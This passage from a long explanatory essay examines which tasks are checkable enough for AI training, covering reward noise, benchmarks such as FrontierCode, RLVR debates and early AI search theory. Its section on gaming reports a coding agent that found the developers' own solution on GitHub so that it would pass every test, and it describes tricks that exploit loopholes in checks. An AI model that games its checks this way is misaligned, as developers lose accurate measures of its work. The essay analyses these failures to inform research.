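where t_fb(i) is the time before a mistake would show and S_nm is the checker's stock of experience. A compiler can reveal some programming errors in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail. Reading the investment proposal might take only an hour, but the model counts the whole wait as a cost, because the expert remains responsible for the outcome. On this basis Catalini and colleagues class corporate strategy as prohibitively expensive to verify, which agrees with its place in the table above.

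More experience makes verification cheaper only if experts' wages don't rise too quickly with it. If wages are proportional to experience raised to the power of 1.5, for example, doubling the checker's experience makes verification about 41% more expensive.

The paper assumes that costs behave this way and doesn't estimate them from data. "If and only if" is also too strong, even within the model. There, the harm from unchecked work is proportional to how far the AI's aims depart from what people want, so a perfectly aligned AI would cause none. The paper does assume that alignment decays when AI can do more than people can check, but the condition is still better read as a rule for when someone can afford to confirm that the work is sound.

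### Two meanings of "verify"

Karpathy uses "verify" differently from Catalini and colleagues. He means that a machine scores a very large number of practice attempts while the model is learning. In their economic model, a person checks the finished work when someone wants to use it.

If a verification process becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automatic test, the paper reclassifies it as part of doing the work. Most of what Karpathy calls verifying therefore affects c_A, the cost of automation, and c_H covers the human judgement that remains.

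A task can be easy to check before use but hard to check during training, or the reverse. A person can tell in seconds whether an AI-written joke is funny, but training needs far more checks than people have time to make. A computer can score quarterly sales automatically, so an AI could practise raising them in a simulated company, but it may take years to discover that its methods drove away loyal customers. Karpathy's account implies that AI should become good at raising the sales figure, whereas Catalini and colleagues would consider this one of the more dangerous uses of AI.

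The two accounts also differ on tasks that nobody can check. Karpathy expects AI to lag on them. In the simplified version of the economic model, the cost of using AI for a task, c_A(i), is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power (together with reusable knowledge). With enough computing power, AI therefore becomes cheaper than people at every task, including those whose results people can't afford to verify. The economists build this into the formula rather than derive it from evidence about training, so their paper offers little evidence on whether AI will automate checkable tasks first. It examines what happens if AI becomes able to do the other tasks as well.

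The disagreement matters in practice for Karpathy's council of AI judges. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI makes checking look cheaper while hiding mistakes, because the AI judging the work may miss the same mistakes as the AI that did it. They represent this risk with a penalty, which they assume is large. A council could still be useful for training if its members' errors differed enough to cancel out, but adding judges won't correct an error they all make.

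## Which properties make a check usable for training?

A model can't learn from every score, even though a panel of AI judges can score anything. Wei listed five properties that make a task easy to train on. Karpathy's November 2025 text, as quoted by Willison (2025), lists three, which overlap with Wei's. Karpathy's "efficient" (the system can make many attempts) covers Wei's "fast" and "scalable", as well as the cost of making the attempts, which Wei leaves out. Karpathy's "rewardable" requires an automatic score. Wei never says that the check must be automatic, but he wants each solution checked within seconds and many checked at once, which more or less rules out human checkers.

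| Property | What it requires | Wei's term | Karpathy's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | People agree on which solutions are good | objective truth | none |
| Quick in bulk | A computer can score very many attempts in the time available | fast, scalable | efficient, rewardable |
| Resettable | The system can start the same task again | none | resettable |
| Accurate | The score closely follows the quality of the solution | low noise | none |
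| Graded | The score separates better attempts from worse ones | continuous reward | none |
| Within reach | The model sometimes succeeds | none | none |
| Hard to game | A high score requires doing the task | none | none |

Neither list includes the last two properties. Wei's law excludes impossible tasks, but a possible task can still be far beyond the model being trained.

### Agreement and fresh starts

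Suppose two editors score a model's summaries, and one likes them short while the other likes detail. The same summary gets a high score from one and a low score from the other, so training pushes the model in opposite directions. If one editor does most of the scoring, the model learns that editor's taste. Collecting more scores doesn't help, because the editors' disagreement isn't random error that would average out.

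Code review has this problem, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives an idea of its size. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a shared codebase, to review pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) without knowing who had written them. Some were human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Some of the shortfall may come from the artificial conditions, since the reviewers couldn't run their usual automatic tools, but METR also attributes part of it to personal judgement.

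Resetting matters because a training step compares several attempts at one problem, and the comparison is fair only if the problem stays the same. A mathematics question doesn't change when a model gets it wrong. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, consider an agent that phones a bank to settle a billing dispute. A bad first call might lock the customer's account, and the agent can't undo that call before trying again. Developers can build a simulated bank for it to practise on, but the agent then also learns whatever the simulation gets wrong.

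### Speed

A million checks that take 2 seconds each would take about 23 days on one machine, but about 33 minutes on a thousand machines. A fairly slow check can therefore still be usable if many copies of it can run at once, so it makes sense for Wei to list speed and scalability separately.

Extra machines help only within a training step, though. Each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so it has to wait for the previous scores. DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each. With 512 machines and a 2-second check, the waiting would total less than six hours. If the check took a day, the waiting would total more than 28 years, however many machines DeepSeek bought. Developers could take fewer and larger steps, but not few enough to train on something as slow to check as Wei's diet.

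### Errors in the check

A check can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. How much harm it does by accepting wrong answers depends on how hard the problem is.

An error rate that hardly matters on easy problems can leave most of the accepted answers wrong on hard ones, where developers most want progress. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model gets 1% of 10,000 answers right, the check accepts the 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are right. If the model gets half its answers right, the same check accepts 5,000 right answers and 250 wrong ones, and the share rises to about 95%.

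This would ruin a method that collected the accepted answers and trained the model to imitate them, since five out of six would be wrong. Reinforcement learning copes better because it also learns from rejections. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the check accepts and r the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer scores 1 with probability 1 − r and otherwise 0, so its average score is 1 − r. The average score of a wrong answer is a. The gap between them is

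(1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r

or 1 minus both error rates. In the example it is 0.95.

The gap carries straight through to the training step. If p is the share of answers that are right, the average score over all attempts is a + p(1 − a − r). Subtracting this from the two averages gives the average advantages over a large group of attempts:

right answers: (1 − p)(1 − a − r)

wrong answers: −p(1 − a − r)

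With a perfect check these would be 1 − p and −p. So random errors weaken the average push towards right answers without reversing it, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1, as with a coin toss, the scores carry no information about which answers are right, though some models have improved when trained on random scores. If they add up to more than 1, training favours wrong answers.

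That result is reassuring, but it describes an average, which takes many attempts to show up. When only 1% of answers are right, most of the individual rewards still go to wrong ones. The derivation also assumes that errors fall at random, and errors in real checks often don't. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how tests of code go wrong. Tests that leave out some situations accept programs that fail in those situations, and tests that are too specific reject good programs, for example because an error message is worded differently than the test expects. The check will repeat either error every time it is applied to the same kind of answer.

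### Gaming

Now suppose that the wrong answers the check accepts all use one trick, which works every time. The trick scores 1, as a right answer does, but it makes up nearly 5% of the model's attempts while right answers make up 1%, so at first training reinforces it about five times as often. As the model uses the trick more, the check accepts a larger share of wrong answers, so an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the error rate afterwards.

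Resistance to gaming should be listed separately from Wei's "low noise," which requires a score to be tightly correlated with quality. A score can meet that requirement on ordinary answers but stop tracking quality on the unusual answers that training pushes a model toward. DeepSeek encountered this problem with its learned reward models.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), a coding agent was given real tasks from open-source projects, and in several runs it found the human developers' solution on GitHub, the public site where the projects keep their code. Copying that solution would pass every test. METR read through the runs and discarded these, which is feasible for a few dozen runs but not for the millions of attempts in a large training run. If a loophole turns up by chance in one attempt out of 100,000, a training run as long as R1-Zero's would find and reward it about 53 times.

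Lu and colleagues try to find the loopholes first. Their benchmark, FrontierCode, is a set of programming tasks from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. The person who writes a task also tries to pass its check with a deliberately wrong solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. They then write an unusual but correct solution to see whether the check rejects it, and Devin looks for more ways to cheat. This is sensible, but a few people and one agent will try far fewer solutions than a model does in training.

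### Reach and partial credit

If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. An even chance takes about 693,000 attempts. A faster or more accurate check doesn't improve these odds, and without a success a right-or-wrong score teaches the model nothing about the problem.

Partial credit can make a check more usable for training. If a job has six stages and a model has a one in ten chance of getting through each, it completes the whole job once in a million attempts. A check that looks only at the finished job therefore gives the model almost nothing to learn from. If the check also gives credit for each stage, one attempt in ten earns some credit from the start, and 57% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one that earns credit. As training improves the first stage, more attempts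 reach the second, and so on. This assumes that the check can tell whether a stage has gone well, which may be as hard as judging the whole job.

Wei admits that most benchmarks score an answer only as right or wrong, but he suggests that averaging these scores over many examples gives a continuous reward. The average does measure a model's ability more finely, which helps in comparing two models. It doesn't help with the six-stage job, because an average over many problems can't show which of two failed attempts at the same problem came closer. Wei himself defines the property as being able to rank many solutions to a single problem. Averaging over many tests of one program comes nearer to that, since a program that passes seven tests out of ten has probably got further than one that passes two.

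Reach is also the only property on the list that depends on the model as much as on the task. A problem and its check can be useless for training this year's model and ideal for training next year's. So nobody can predict when AI will learn a task just by knowing how checkable it is.

### Checks that need an answer key

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero on the AIME, a school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers. You can't tell from the number 204 alone whether it is the right answer to a question. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without an answer key, checking an answer is almost as hard as finding it. A proof checker such as Lean needs no key, and it works just as well on a theorem that nobody has proved before.

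Unit tests, which run a piece of code and inspect the result, also need only the answer, in the sense that they don't contain the program they are testing. They do usually contain the expected results for particular inputs. One test in METR's 2025 study requires that cutting the word "hello" from position 0 to position 3 gives "hel". Whoever wrote the test had to know that result but not how to write the program.

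Sometimes an old program can stand in for those answers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The hidden check compares the new program's output with that of the slower NetworkX original, so it doesn't need an existing fast solution. It then requires the new program to run at least 5,000 times faster than the original on a set of random networks.

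An answer key can help train a model that makes discoveries, even though it can't confirm them. The key is used only during training, where practice on thousands of solved problems is meant to give the model a skill that also works on unsolved ones. A proof checker, a mathematician or something else then has to confirm what the model finds. Kim describes RLVR as a search for a model whose answers to the practice problems pass the check, and AlphaEvolve, Google's guess-and-check system, as a search for one solution to the problem at hand that passes.

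Kim also suggests that a model can make weaker checks for itself. When it has only written instructions, it can write tests based on them and then look for code that passes. But if the model has misread the instructions, its tests will probably repeat the misreading.

### Eleven hexagons

AlphaEvolve has a language model write programs, runs them, scores the results and builds on the best ones. The model's parameters don't change, so this is search rather than training, but like training it relies on scoring large numbers of attempts. Wei says one of the problems AlphaEvolve worked on, finding the smallest regular hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1, has all five of his properties.

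People agree on the aim, and a program can start a new layout at any time. *DeltaEvolve* (2026), which describes a later system of the same kind, sets out the check. A solution gives the position and rotation of each small hexagon, and the size of the large one. The check tests all 55 pairs of small hexagons for overlap and confirms that all eleven lie inside the large one. Two hexagons don't overlap exactly when a straight line fits between them, and only lines parallel to their sides need to be tried. A computer can do all of this in a fraction of a second. The score is 1/R, where R is the side of the large hexagon, so a slightly tighter valid layout scores slightly higher.

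A valid starting point is also easy to reach. *DeltaEvolve* starts with the small hexagons in a loose grid inside a hexagon of side 8, which wastes space but is valid. A search can improve on this a little at a time, though it can also get stuck. In *ImprovEvolve* (2026), a system packing 17 hexagons settled at an outer hexagon of side 4.619. It found a smaller one, of side 4.6136, only after moving the pieces far out of place and letting its program repair the layout.

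The problem is harder to game than most, but it can still be gamed. Computers round their numbers, so a check normally has to tolerate tiny errors, and a search could exploit this by letting hexagons overlap very slightly. *DeltaEvolve* also includes running time in its final score, so a program could score higher by finishing sooner instead of packing more tightly.

Before AlphaEvolve, the smallest known hexagon that could hold eleven smaller ones had a side length of 3.943. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve reduced this to 3.931, an improvement of 0.3%. It also fitted twelve hexagons into one of side 3.942, so removing one hexagon from that layout would have been enough to beat the old record for eleven. That record was evidently not very hard to beat once someone searched in earnest. AlphaEvolve also cut the side of a box for eleven unit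 cubes from about 2.912 to 2.895.

But Wei's own example of an ideally checkable problem asks for the *smallest* hexagon, and the check can't confirm that one has been found. The check is excellent for measuring progress, since it can show that 3.931 is possible and beats 3.943, but it can't show that 3.930 is impossible. Comparing areas proves only that the side must be at least √11, or about 3.317, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* suggests that analysis by hand could still slightly reduce AlphaEvolve's figure. Showing that no better packing exists would take a proof, which is a different task with a different check.

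### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Software tests have most of the properties on the list, but they measure less than developers want. In a 2025 study, METR compared test results with what developers want. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model never saw the tests that the human developers had written for each task, and its code passed all of them in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

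METR staff then reviewed 15 of the model's submissions by hand, asking whether a maintainer could merge them into the project without substantial further work. None met that standard, though four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of them, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The sample is small and METR calls the repair times rough, but the difference between a 38% score on the tests and no mergeable submissions is large.

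In METR's larger follow-up in 2026, real maintainers reviewed 296 submissions from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents. About half of the submissions that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' tendency to reject good human work. Valid solutions rarely failed the tests. Maintainers also reviewed some submissions that had failed, and they found a valid solution for only one of 27 tasks.

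If training on tests improves mainly what tests measure, the gap between test scores and merge rates should grow as models improve. METR found a hint of this. Test scores rose about 9.6 percentage points a year faster than merge rates, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. METR also warns against treating the gap as a limit on the models' ability. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults.

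FrontierCode is an attempt to turn the maintainers' judgement into a check. Its tasks come with a short description and written guidelines on testing and style, but the model has to work out much of what the maintainers want from the existing code. Maintainers write a list of criteria for each task, and a solution that fails any of the blocking criteria scores zero. Ordinary tests cover some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. One check runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, because tests that pass there don't detect the fault.

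The criteria cover much more than whether the code works. One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but this failed the maintainers' criteria because a later change to the function would split the message in two.

Version 2.0, which Cognition released on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on requirements the model has to work out for itself. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, a good solution fixes both. The models' scores spread further apart under the tougher standard. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

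By 9 November the top score was 49.1%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%, according to a comparison by Anthropic reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The share of solutions fit to merge can be higher than the score, because a solution that clears every blocking criterion can still lose marks on the others. It can't be lower, because no solution can earn more than full marks, so at least 49.1% of Fable's attempts must have cleared every blocking criterion. That is far better than none out of 15, although the tasks and the standard are different. The score still leaves plenty of room for improvement on a kind of work that people usually call checkable.

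Code quality is becoming easier to check, but building the checks takes a lot of work. Each FrontierCode task took a maintainer more than 40 hours. At that rate, a training set of 10,000 tasks would take more than 400,000 hours, or about 200 people working full time for a year. A big AI company could afford that, and language models could do part of the work, but these checks would still take far more work to build than DeepSeek's, which simply compared a boxed number with a known answer.

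### Bad steps are easier to catch

It may be easier to check what a model does along the way. Li and Shi argue that in many practical tasks a program can't measure whether an agent is getting closer to its goal, but can easily detect when it has done something wrong. In the bank example, nobody has a formula for how well a negotiation is going, but a simple rule can detect that the agent called outside business hours or skipped a required identity check.

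Rewarding only the final outcome won't teach an agent to avoid bad actions, and may encourage them, since breaking the rules is often quicker. Li and Shi therefore keep the reward for success and add a penalty whenever a fixed rule detects a bad action.

The penalty also gives the model something to learn from when every attempt fails. They write the total score as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ is the score for the steps taken and β is its weight. The variance of R, a measure of how much scores differ within a group of attempts, is

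Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

where Cov measures how far the two scores move together. If every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero. Any learning has to come from the middle term. Suppose four attempts at fixing a bug all fail and one of them also deletes a database, for a penalty of 1. The mean score is −0.25, so the destructive attempt gets an advantage of −0.75 and the others get +0.25 each. In Li and Shi's version the penalty falls on the destructive action itself, not on the whole attempt.

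They tested the method on a benchmark in which a small model, with 4 billion parameters, does tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. With the penalty, harmful actions fell from 3.71 per task to 0.66. The model also took about three times as many useful actions as before, so it wasn't avoiding harm simply by doing less. But learning to avoid harmful actions didn't make it better at completing tasks. Its success rate was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the noise.

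Training a model with only a penalty makes it worse. When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and left only the penalty, the model's success rate fell to zero in every run, because the surest way to avoid bad actions is to do nothing. Even with the reward, the method worked reliably only when they also gave credit for obeying each rule and showed the model a few examples of good behaviour at the start. They tested the method only on simulated office tasks and standard benchmarks, so we don't yet know how well it works on live phone calls, where each mistake reaches a real customer.

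## Does training on checked answers add ability or bring out what is there?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a model that already solves a problem sometimes. This complicates the verifiability claim, because the ability may come from pretraining and RLVR may add nothing new.

Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

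pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@k on a benchmark is an average over the benchmark's problems. Suppose a test has two problems and a pretrained model solves each in 5% of attempts. After RLVR, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 5% | 99.4% |
| After RLVR | 45% | 50% |

On single attempts, the trained model looks nine times better than the pretrained model. Given 100 attempts at each problem, though, the pretrained model solves nearly all of them and the trained model only half. Training has made one existing ability reliable, but the model has lost another. It would look like a new ability if the trained model solved a problem that the pretrained model had failed hundreds of times.

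The measure can overstate or understate a model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A problem that a model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts will look unsolvable in about 77% of tests that allow 256 attempts.

### The case against new ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models with the same models after RLVR. The mathematics comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks.

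The trained models did better on single attempts, but the pretrained ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva benchmark, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. On the 2024 AIME, a pretrained model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems to rule out lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the pretrained model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23. They also found that the pretrained model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems.

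They saw the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. The comparison is less clear there because the starting models had already received further training. One of the programming models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before its own RLVR began, so its "before" score already included some of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR methods make models better at finding solutions they could already produce but don't give them new ways to reason. They left open whether much more training would change the result. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k at every k.

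Their results also suggest that RLVR leaves a lot of existing ability unused. With each of six training algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the pretrained model's pass@256.

### Problems gained and lost

A falling pass@k can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and saw the usual crossover on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

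| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 64.5% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| After RLVR | 77.5% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 93.0% |

They also followed individual problems through training. Some that the pretrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. Most of the gains came early, and the losses built up later. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

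This happens because a problem the model solves even once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100%. More practice on it can't improve that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a rare correct one.

When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the pretrained model's on difficult benchmarks. Eight failures provide no training signal if the group's mean score is subtracted from each score, but Chen and colleagues instead gave every failure a score of −1. Training then makes the failed answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%,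 a gain of only three problems out of 30.

Longer training might also add ability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains alone don't settle the dispute, because better selection among old abilities could also produce them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which long, carefully controlled training did extend what a model could solve.

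In their own experiments on five models, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They then ran three rounds in which they showed each model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit and then applied RLVR. Over the three rounds, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points. This is good evidence that a few examples can make training on checked answers much more useful, but some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

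### What the model has to start with

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) blame the limit on all-or-nothing scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem that it solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised the success rate to 10.2%, while giving partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%.

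Clay and colleagues present this as training going beyond the model's existing abilities, but a model that succeeds in 3.9% of attempts has a pass@128 above 99%, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it could already solve the problem. In another version of the experiment, Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the right answer, so that its success rate was zero. Partial credit then taught it some of the intermediate steps, but it never reached the answer. Somebody also had to know the solution to award the partial credit.

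A stronger argument for new ability is that models can learn to combine skills they already have. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in turn to 52814 gives 28145 and then 58145.

Qu taught three small models to do each operation almost perfectly on its own, without showing them any sequences that mixed operations. None of the models solved any of 150 mixed problems, even with 64 attempts at each. After RLVR, two of the models still solved none, but Gemma-3-1B solved 47.6% on a single attempt and 50% within 64 attempts. Before RLVR, Gemma had solved only 6 of the 2,000 training problems within 64 attempts.

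The other two models needed examples. Training one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate 100 worked sequences raised its single-attempt success rate from zero to 6.4%, and RLVR then raised it to 45.2%. RLVR also raised its pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%, so it had done more than make the model consistent on problems it could already solve. With 300 examples, the model was already at 75.1% before RLVR, which mainly improved its reliability.

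Qu concludes that nobody can tell whether RLVR creates abilities without knowing what the model could do before training. This is the most convincing answer to the dispute so far, because it explains both kinds of result. But the evidence comes from small models on an artificial task, and Qu did not show that measuring the separate skills predicts the outcome better than counting complete successes.

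In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) claims to settle the matter the other way with a theorem. Liu treats a model as a fixed set of strategies and training as a change in the probability of using each one. These probabilities must add up to 1, so using one strategy more means using another less. If each strategy solves some problem that no other strategy can, any improvement in pass@1 must make some problem harder to solve. The proof is sound for such a model, but it assumes that training can't create or improve a strategy, which is most of what the dispute is about.

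### Random and wrong rewards

If the check is what teaches the model, replacing it with noise should stop the learning. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500. They kept the training procedure the same and changed only what earned a reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
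| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards unrelated to correctness produced almost three-quarters of the normal gain. Other Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, but Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers. Rewarding correct answers also had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the models' training data. Weak and spurious rewards changed scores on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

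Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with a pattern in Qwen2.5-Math's answers. In 65% of them, the model wrote a Python program and predicted its output without running it. These answers were right much more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of such answers above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence made Llama models perform much worse.

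Random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO limits how far a token's probability can change in one update. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a limit of 20%. A token with probability 0.85 can't reach the upper limit, which would be 1.02. It can fall below the lower limit of 0.68, and GRPO then blocks further decreases but still allows increases. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become likelier. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the steady improvement disappeared and scores rose or fell by chance.

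Wu and colleagues think the main cause was that Qwen's training data included the test questions. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly. It completed none of the questions from a newer benchmark. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved the model reliably, and the model trained with them scored higher than the original model's best of 16 attempts.

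This shows that the model had memorised much of the test, but not that memory caused the whole gain, since long sums differ from competition mathematics in other ways. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes a pure memory explanation less likely. It trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens accompanied by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and assigned rewards at random. The model's accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

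The results also depend on the training questions. Clay and colleagues reproduced Qwen's improvement with 100 mathematics questions. When they used 10,000 varied questions, the improvement nearly vanished on one benchmark and scores fell on another. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates.

A large part of some reported gains from training may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Chen and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.5% on MATH-500, about 15 points higher than Shao and colleagues did. Chen's team used different test conditions, including more lenient rules for finding the answer in the model's output. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with better prompting.

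### Who gets the credit

If RLVR mostly brings out what pretraining supplied, the pace of progress depends on data and pretraining, and checks determine where that progress becomes visible. AI would be good at mathematics and code partly because people have published a lot of both, and it should improve slowly at checkable tasks that few people have written about until developers supply examples. If RLVR adds ability, a good check should be enough for progress even on those tasks, and the verifiability claim would be much stronger.

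So far the evidence suggests that pretraining supplies most of the component skills, while RLVR makes them reliable and sometimes combines them. Answers to Qu's digit puzzles could be checked perfectly, yet two of the three models learned nothing from the check without examples, though it helped a great deal with them. But most of these experiments used small models and little training. Chen and colleagues' runs lasted 140 steps, far fewer than R1-Zero's, so they may be weak evidence of what the largest companies' training can do.

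Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability on long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% a step, it will complete the proof in about 36% of attempts, even though it could already do every step before. A developer with a budget of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get no complete proofs before the training and would get hundreds after it.

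AI has now solved long-open problems such as VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis. The models can't have recalled these proofs, because nobody had written them down. But they may have learned all the necessary techniques in pretraining, and we can't tell from the proofs whether RLVR taught them anything more than to combine those techniques reliably. Testing this would require giving the pretrained versions of the same models the same tools and the same number of attempts.

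## Where did the idea appear before modern machine learning?

By the 1950s AI researchers were already separating the test for an answer from the search for one, and they used the test to define what a problem was. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever.

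McCarthy pointed out that all such problems have the same form. A test is a procedure that turns an input into a result, so solving the problem means working backwards from the desired result to an input that produces it. For example, if the procedure multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, working backwards from 91 means finding 7 and 13.

A machine can do this without insight by trying every possible input. Because the test may never finish on some wrong input, the machine avoids getting stuck by giving the first input one step, then the first two inputs two steps each, and so on. This procedure finds a solution if one exists, but runs forever if none does. McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay.

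Wei claims that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, but gives no deadline. Taken literally, the claim therefore adds little to what McCarthy had already shown for any problem whose solution a computer can write down.

McCarthy mainly wanted to do better than this. He first suggested using the data in the problem when generating candidates, and then suggested trying combinations of procedures that had already come up. He thought each refinement would help on hard problems but delay the start. He complained that all these methods included no concept of partial success, although a searcher benefits greatly from knowing when they are close to a solution. Wei's fifth property, a score that ranks solutions, meets the same need.

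McCarthy also noted that some worthwhile problems aren't well-defined in his sense. A problem doesn't meet his definition if some answers are better than others and there is no way to decide in a reasonable time whether the current one can be improved. Wei's hexagon problem is an example because the available check can't confirm that a packing is the smallest, though beating the record of 3.931 would be a well-defined problem.

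He was never enthusiastic about working from the test alone. In his *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982), he recalls that he wrote the paper in the summer of 1952 and that the idea didn't seem promising to him even then. He spent most of his time on methods that used knowledge of facts, but couldn't yet make them definite enough to publish.

### Why blind search fails

Marvin Minsky adopted McCarthy's definition in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), a survey of the young field. He wrote that in one sense all well-defined problems are trivial, because a blind search will eventually find any solution that exists. But searching every path through checkers involves about 10^40 choices of move, and searching every path through chess involves about 10^120. A computer that examined a billion billion moves a second would need about 300 trillion years for checkers. Minsky said that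 even a computer made from all the particles in the galaxy would be far too slow for chess.

Minsky then argued that a searcher who can tell which of two attempts is better still does no better, on that basis alone, than by trying everything. The searcher also needs some reason to expect that good attempts resemble other good attempts, so that a success suggests where to look next. He called this a heuristic connection.

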